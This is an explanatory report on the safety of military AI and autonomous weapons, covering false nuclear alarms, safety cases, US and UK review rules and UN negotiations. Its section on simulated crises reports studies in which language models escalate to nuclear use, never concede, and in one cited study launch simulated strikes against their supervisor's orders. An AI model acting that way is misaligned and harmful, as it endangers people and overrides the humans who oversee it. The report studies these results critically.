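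The American false alarms triggered military responses before they ended. In 1979, fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines. The warning equipment continually sent messages reporting zero missiles to show that the link was working, and a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Petrov had less evidence. Soviet doctrine required him to report the attack to headquarters, but he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he distrusted the new computer system. He reported a malfunction instead. Scharre notes that nobody knows how headquarters would have responded to a report of a real attack, so it is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war.

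Independent sensors are especially valuable because nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. About 99 percent of its alarms would be false. If officers acted only when a second, independent system with the same error rates agreed, about 9 percent of the alarms they acted on would be false. Software that merged both systems' reports into a single assessment could remove this protection by hiding disagreements between them.

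### Language models in simulated crises

If officials use general-purpose AI models to assess an enemy's intentions or list possible responses, the models could affect nuclear decisions without controlling any weapons. Researchers have therefore tested how such models behave in fictional crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

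| Model | Share of its games with actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use | Share with actions at or above the level of strategic nuclear threats | Share with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

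GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its share of wins rose from zero to 75 percent. Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one test and behave aggressively in another. However, only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

The rules encouraged escalation because the side that chose the higher level gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The simulation also included random accidents, which could only make an action more severe. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 of these accidents in the 21 games. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both of them GPT-5.2's, though the model had already chosen very severe actions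 on those turns.

Payne's best-known figure, that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of games, is also easy to misread. It appears to count every action above a certain level, and some of the higher levels are threats, not attacks. A per-game figure is also much higher than a per-move figure. The games averaged about 31 moves between the two players, so if each move independently had a 10 percent chance of going above that level, 96 percent of games would include at least one such move.

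Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would act. They suggest that models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve and contains little about accepting defeat. Their objection is a strong one against using models in place of human players, but it matters less when assessing an AI adviser, because the assessment is meant to test the adviser's own behaviour.

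*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gave models no incentive to win. It put each version of 151 scenarios to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, but threatened it in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the setting of Payne's games probably contributed a lot to its nuclear use there.

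The models' answers were the same in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent only some runs produced a nuclear option. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The study also has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice questions left out options such as consulting an ally or asking for more information.

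The language of the question can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues had nine models play a board game in which only the model's side had nuclear weapons. Each model first read the same history of nine earlier rounds. They report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Launching was always the winning move, so the results can show differences between languages but not how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis.

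These studies extend work from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in games between invented nations and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

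The instability is a more practical warning than these percentages, which don't predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis. Reviewers who repeat a question to check a model's consistency should also ask it with and without a deadline, and in every language its users will work in.

### Defences against spread

**Varied software** can stop one flaw from disabling a whole fleet. Suppose half of the 100 batteries run one program and half run another, and each program has its own shared cause of failure with the same 5 percent share as before. The chance that all 100 batteries fail together falls from 1.8 percent a year to about one in a million. But the chance that at least 50 fail together rises to 3.6 percent, because there are now two shared causes.

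The programs may also have more in common than their designers expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written for the same simplified missile-defence problem. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Similarly, two classifiers trained on the same recordings could both fail on cases missing from those recordings. Each program also needs its own tests, so a fixed test budget provides less evidence about each.

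**Staged updates** expose a few batteries to a new fault before it reaches the rest. If five batteries run an update for a week, the chance of seeing a fault that appears on one battery-day in 20 is 83 percent, but for a fault that appears on one in 1,000 it is only 3 percent. A trial at the home base would also miss a fault like the one in the F-22s, which appeared only when they crossed the International Date Line. Disconnecting the launchers makes the trial safer, as it does in tests on ordinary air traffic.

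Delaying an update is dangerous when it fixes a serious fault. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the missile it might have helped to stop. An air force therefore needs a faster way to deliver urgent fixes, and a way to return every battery to the previous version if the new one makes things worse.

**Limits on shots per activation** reduce the damage a fault can do, even if no one understands the fault. If each battery may fire only twice before a person must reactivate it, the shared fault described above could cause at most 200 wrong shots before crews intervene, instead of 1,600. However, a crew facing six attackers would have to reactivate the battery twice within about half a minute.

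An armed force can also set up a halt for its own weapons, similar to a stock exchange's trading halt. Headquarters could suspend automatic fire everywhere if several batteries fire at unexpected tracks within a minute. But a real mass attack also makes many batteries fire at once, so the halt could stop automatic fire when it is most needed. Requiring separate evidence of a fault, such as a battery firing into a friendly air corridor, would reduce this risk.

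Hotlines can help after an accidental attack if a government wants to explain it and has time to. They are too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds. Scharre also doubts that Soviet leaders would have believed an American denial in 1983, because the United States would have denied a real attack too. A call is more convincing if it comes with something the other side can check, such as aircraft turning back.

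**Human control of nuclear launch** has wide support. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised it in some form, according to Jensen and colleagues, and US lawmakers have proposed a law banning launches initiated by AI. The false alarms support keeping people in control, because in each case someone questioned what the computers reported. But three well-known alarms are too few to establish how reliable human judgement is, and a fatal mistake might have left nobody to study it.

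A promise of human control also doesn't cover what information the person will receive. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the warnings against sensors that the faults had not affected. A leader who saw only an AI model's summary would still make the final decision, but would have no comparable way to discover that a warning was false.

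## Deciding on release and watching the system in service

Officials eventually have to decide whether crews may use the example battery, in which firing modes and under which limits. By then the programme has a hazard log, test results and measurements of how well the crew catches errors. No formula turns these into a decision, so they need a way to see how the evidence fits together and what is missing.

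### A safety case for the battery

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British military programmes have to produce one. US programmes that follow Standard 882E rely mainly on the hazard log and a signed acceptance of each remaining risk.

The argument starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, for example that the battery will fire at a friendly aircraft no more than once in 500 busy days while it guards this airbase and its crew approves every shot. "The battery is safe" is too vague. Smaller claims support the main one, and each needs its own evidence. The evidence in this outline is invented.

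| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier rarely flags friendly aircraft | Its error rate on recorded traffic should hold for similar traffic | 3,000 tracks recorded at the base with the launcher disconnected | Few recordings of damaged jets, and none of a new training jet |
| A broken IFF receiver won't lead to a wrong shot | The interlock blocks shots at aircraft when the receiver fails its test | A proof of the interlock's software and a log of hourly tests | The test can't reveal a broken transponder on an aircraft |
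| The crew catches most remaining false alarms | Crews with independent evidence reject wrong labels | Exercises with inserted faults | In a raid of six attackers, the operator has time to check only two |
| A shared fault can't cause many wrong shots | A person must reactivate each battery after two shots | Trials of the limit on the real launcher | A hurried crew may reactivate the battery without checking |
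| The battery still stops attackers | Tests cover the expected threats | Ten live firings without a failure | Ten firings show only that the failure rate is below 26 percent |

One gap can outweigh a lot of good evidence. The figure of one wrong shot in 500 busy days assumes that the battery's IFF receiver works. The earlier fault tree gave one wrong shot every two days when the receiver has failed without reporting a fault. If that happens on just one busy day in 100, the average becomes

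0.99 × 1/500 + 0.01 × 1/2 ≈ 0.007 wrong shots per busy day

or one every 143 busy days. The rare fault then causes more than two-thirds of the wrong shots, so the hourly test of the receiver may be worth more than a better classifier.

### Why a safety case can mislead

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway after decades of service. The contractor left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and the safety case missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft.

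Nancy Leveson writes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends that they try to show the system is unsafe instead.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who run the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases". It is hard to know whether such changes work, because organisations that adopt or reform safety cases usually change other things at the same time.

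The battery's customer could pay a second team to write the opposite case, beginning "This battery will shoot down a friendly aircraft because…". That team would have a reason to think of the damaged jet with the dead transponder. An assessor can also ask what the designers changed as a result of writing their case. If they changed nothing, they probably wrote it after making all the decisions.

### The review in Directive 3000.09

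The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons twice, and all three must approve each time. It doesn't require a safety case.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
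| Human judgement | The design allows it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, procedures and training allow it |
| Limits on time and area | The design ends an engagement or gets an operator's input if it can't stay within them | No separate check |
| Risk to people and objects that aren't targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring changes in the environment, data and use |
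| Testing | Plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions and enemy action, and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and displays are clear and show the system's status |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A full legal review |

For weapons that use AI, both reviews also cover the department's ethical principles. The two blanks in the right-hand column are less serious than they look, because the Directive's general testing rules require confidence that a weapon keeps to its limits. An assessor would still want the risk to bystanders checked again on the finished weapon.

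The Directive requires testing to meet a "sufficient standard" in view of what an unintended engagement could do. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but doesn't set any. Two groups of officials could therefore reach different decisions from the battery's test results while both following the rules.

All the approving officials also belong to the organisation that wants the weapon. The operational test office has a representative in the working group that supports those officials, but no vote.

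### What escapes the review

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft against attacking equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against attacking equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

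The example battery may not qualify for the exemption, even though it guards a staffed base under an operator's supervision. The exemption covers defence against attacks that are time-critical or that try to overwhelm the defences, and an attack by a lone aircraft on a quiet night may be neither. The operator must also be able to stop an engagement in time, which is arguably impossible with five seconds per track. If the battery fails either condition, it needs the full review. The programme has to document why it thinks the exemption applies, both before development and before fielding.

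An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and commanders need approval to use it outside the exemption. If they wanted to move the battery to the front line to hunt aircraft, the senior officials would have to review it first.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. The Directive doesn't define "substantially". Adding a new type of target clearly requires a new review and correcting a spelling mistake on a display clearly doesn't, but a monthly retraining of the classifier might or might not.

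The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but may not use this provision to waive the testing rules. The provision sets no expiry date for waivers, so one granted in an emergency could become permanent unless the deputy secretary sets an end date. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must tell Congress about every waiver and, until the end of 2029, report each year on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

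### How British rules differ

The UK's Ministry of Defence published rules for military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They apply to all military AI, from planning to use, so they cover targeting software as well as weapons. The major parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Project teams assess and record the ethical risks, and refer more serious ones to more senior people.

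After the Nimrod inquiry the ministry also created a regulator for military aviation, which is now part of the Defence Safety Authority. The authority is separate from the programmes that buy equipment and can start its own accident inquiries. It still answers to the defence secretary, so it is not independent of the government.

The British approach covers more systems than the American review, and would cover the example battery whether or not an operator supervised it. The American review involves more senior people, who can stop a programme at two definite points. Neither approach sets an error rate that the battery's classifier must achieve. Because both governments keep most weapon failures secret, there is no good way to tell which approach prevents more accidents.

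### Where the rules stood in December 2026

**The Directive.** In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite Directive 3000.09. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published a new edition, though it may have finished one without announcing it. A 2023 law gives it 30 days to notify the congressional defence committees of any change and explain why. Until a new edition appears, the 2023 text remains the best guide to the review.

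**The defence bill.** The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would write the Directive's review into law, according to Liang. This matters because the Pentagon can rewrite its own Directive but can't repeal a statute. The bill would also require:

- a way for operators to supervise a weapon and stop it
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how the system selected its targets
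- a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- a ban on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The fail-safe provision would need careful drafting. Manual control is a sensible fallback against one slow drone, but the battery's crew would have no time to use it against missiles travelling at 1,000 metres per second. The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the use of AI to select nuclear targets, which a separate Senate bill would prohibit.

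The House committee's version is less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update its Directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the choices to the department. Congress had still not settled the annual bill in early December, so it was uncertain whether any of the Senate's safety provisions would become law.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Some drafts contained engineering requirements. The December 2025 text, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), called for limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. It would also have required weapons to be able to deactivate in time or destroy themselves, and would have barred machine learning from significantly changing a mission's limits without human intervention.

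A later draft, from July 2026, required testing in realistic and variable conditions, and required that the functions for selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported these provisions, but objected in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and had dropped a rule restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The reasoning behind that rule is similar to a safety engineer's, because a tank is still a military object when the weapon arrives, while a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

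The chair made further changes in the expert group's last week, recorded in the United Nations' meeting transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). One passage had required states to ensure an understanding of the weapon. The chair thought this too difficult to ensure, so the revised passage required only that people *can* understand it. Under the first wording, states would have had to test whether the example battery's crews understand the system, whereas a clear manual might satisfy the second.

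The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The agreed elements include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, and Russia said states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. In a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey said the elements create no new legal obligations and should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

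At the review conference in November, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the conference chair described the result more positively, as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument. Neither account mentions any engineering requirement, so the conference appears to have added none for the battery's designers.

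### Logs, health displays and updates

A weapon's approval rests on evidence about past conditions, but the conditions around the battery start to change as soon as it enters service. Airlines alter their routes, the air force buys a new drone, and attackers learn which approaches work.

The battery therefore needs a recorder that saves the radar data, classifier scores, IFF exchanges, firing mode and software version for every flagged track. It should also save what the crew saw on the screen, since a correct value in the computer doesn't help an operator who can't see it. Someone at headquarters has to read these logs routinely to find faults before they cause an accident, not only to explain one afterwards.

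The crew needs its own view of the battery's health. The Directive requires displays to give "transparent feedback on system status", which for the battery should include when each safeguard last passed a test. A green light that means "no fault reported" is misleading if a failed receiver can't report faults. The list of current faults should stay on the screen until the incoming watch acknowledges it.

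Each update requires a decision about how much to test again. Under the Directive, testers must check that a change has not degraded critical safety features and identify any new operating state. The battery's operating states might include standby, firing with approval and automatic fire. The test office may order further tests for each new or revised state, and a change in how the system moves between states can require new operational tests of the whole weapon. Strictness is sensible here because a misunderstood change of state led to the second Patriot shoot-down of 2003.

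The Directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. Rapid correction is valuable when a classifier starts to mislabel a friendly jet, but every correction makes some of the old test results less relevant. The number of updates may well rise. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which sets procedures for developing software with AI's help, took effect on 8 September 2026. If AI lets programmers write an update in a day, testing could become the slowest step, and the pressure to shorten testing will grow.

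Programmes should decide before release what would make them withdraw a version. For the battery, one launch order against a friendly aircraft might be enough, even if the interlock blocked it. A battery commander should be able to return to the previous version without asking permission, because the faulty one would stay in use during a long approval process. The exception is an update that fixed a worse fault, since going back would restore that fault. The crew therefore needs to know in advance which versions are safe to return to.

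### Near misses and inquiries

Near misses give warning much sooner than accidents do. For the battery, a useful definition of a near miss is a friendly aircraft that the classifier flags and IFF fails to clear, leaving only the crew to prevent the shot. By the fault tree's figures, each battery has one near miss every ten busy days, 50 times as often as a wrong shot.

Headquarters would therefore expect ten near misses from one battery in 100 busy days. If something doubled the rate, headquarters would have about an 84 percent chance of counting 16 or more, a total that occurs only about 5 percent of the time at the normal rate. The expected number of wrong shots over the same period would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, which is too small a change to notice. Crews won't recognise every near miss at the time, so headquarters should compare the logs with flight records afterwards.

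Some near misses leave no trace in the data, such as an operator who almost pressed the wrong button. People report these only if they don't expect punishment. One model is NASA's reporting system for civil aviation, which has collected confidential reports from US pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976 and removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. An armed force can't publish its weapons' weaknesses as openly, but it can share reports among its own units and suppliers, as the Senate's proposed repository might allow. A voluntary system can't measure how often errors occur, because nobody knows what share of them people report.

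After a serious mishap, the investigators should be independent of the programme, the crew's commanders and the supplier. The US armed services already separate safety investigations, which promise witnesses confidentiality, from investigations that can lead to discipline. The confidentiality encourages frank testimony but keeps much of the best evidence about causes from the public. Investigators of an AI-enabled weapon also need the exact version of the model and the data that trained it. The military should secure access to both in the original contract, because a supplier facing blame has little reason to hand them over later.

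### Three explanations of military accidents

What an armed force learns from an inquiry depends partly on what it thinks causes accidents. Perrow's theory of normal accidents attributes them to complexity and tight coupling. On this view, another safeguard can add to the danger, because it gives the system one more part that can interact with the others in unexpected ways. The theory therefore implies that the armed force should simplify the system, slow it down, or not build it.

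A second group of researchers drew nearly the opposite lesson from organisations that seemed to avoid disasters. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied US aircraft carriers, which have few serious accidents even though crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, give several people overlapping duties, investigate small errors and let junior sailors stop a dangerous operation. Under this theory, the battery should have experienced crews who can challenge an order to fire.

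The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found more dangerous incidents than one would expect from the optimistic theory, even in an organisation that cared intensely about safety. The Gettysburg case is also a problem for that theory. The cruiser was protecting an aircraft carrier, the theory's best-known example, when it fired at the carrier's own jets. Defenders could reply that the ships had barely trained together and nobody challenged the mistake forcefully, so the group lacked the habits the theory recommends. That reply is reasonable, but if any organisation that has an accident no longer counts as highly reliable, no accident can disprove the theory.

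Both theories concentrate on the period when a system is in use. Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks further back, at how militaries buy and develop software. Programmes often fix their requirements years in advance and hear from operators too late to change the design. The crew then inherits confusing displays and known faults, and an accident may look like an operator's error although its causes are much older. Ding examines four cases, including the Vincennes and Patriot shoot-downs. The other two are:

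- **USS John S. McCain, 2017.** The destroyer collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. While moving the controls between touch-screen consoles, the crew lost track of which one was steering the ship.
- **The Kabul airlift, 2021.** Air Force planning software ran into trouble as evacuation flights surged, but developers who worked closely with its users were able to fix it quickly.

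This explanation fits the Patriot case particularly well because it accounts for a known fault that stayed in the system for years. It also suggests that an assessor can look for problems before an accident by checking whether operators tried early versions of the battery's display and what the designers did about their complaints. But four cases can't show how much of the risk comes from development. The airlift differed from the other three in many ways, so its better outcome doesn't establish that closer contact with users would have saved the jets in 2003. Many badly run software programmes also never cause an accident. A fairer test would compare similar weapons developed with and without early operator involvement, including those that had no mishaps.

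All three explanations can be true of the same event. Poor development left the fault in Patriot, weak training kept crews from questioning the system, and the automatic mode gave them little time to recover. If investigators stop at the first satisfactory cause, probably only one of these problems will be fixed.

### How quickly to field a weapon

Slow approval can lead to deaths. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the new Autonomous Warfare Command is partly a response to a buying system that can't keep pace with technology. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth also issued guidance in November to reform the long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. If attackers change their drones every few weeks, a defence that takes years to approve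 will be out of date when it arrives. Early use also gives developers the feedback that Ding considers so important.

Supporters of slower review point out that some faults appear only after long testing, that a shot can't be reversed, and that one bad update can affect every battery at once.

A rough calculation shows why neither side is right in every case. Suppose an update lets the battery stop one more attacker in every 100, and a full review takes 60 busy days. Suppose also that the update has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a fault that the review would catch, and that would otherwise cause two wrong shots before the crew went back to the old version. Releasing the update at once would then cause 0.1 wrong shots on average.

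| Attackers per day | Extra attackers that get through during the review | Immediate release does less harm unless a wrong shot is worse than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 attackers getting through |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6 attackers getting through |
| None | 0 | Review costs nothing, so waiting is better |

The same update could warrant immediate release at a base under heavy attack and a full review at a quiet one. The weak point in this calculation is the assumed 1 in 20 chance of a fault, because nobody knows the real chance before testing. If it is actually 1 in 2, the figure of 60 falls to 6. People who want a weapon quickly are likely to assume the lower risk, and for new software they have little data to check that assumption.

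Much of the delay in a review may also have nothing to do with safety. An armed force can shorten the wait for a signature without losing the evidence it would lose by cutting tests. When the need is urgent, officials can release a weapon for one base, with automatic fire against aircraft switched off and an approval that expires after 30 days unless they renew it. Crews get some protection immediately, and officials have to check the logs before renewing the approval. This works only if officials are willing to let the approval lapse, which will be hardest when attacks are continuing and the weapon has not yet hit an unintended target.
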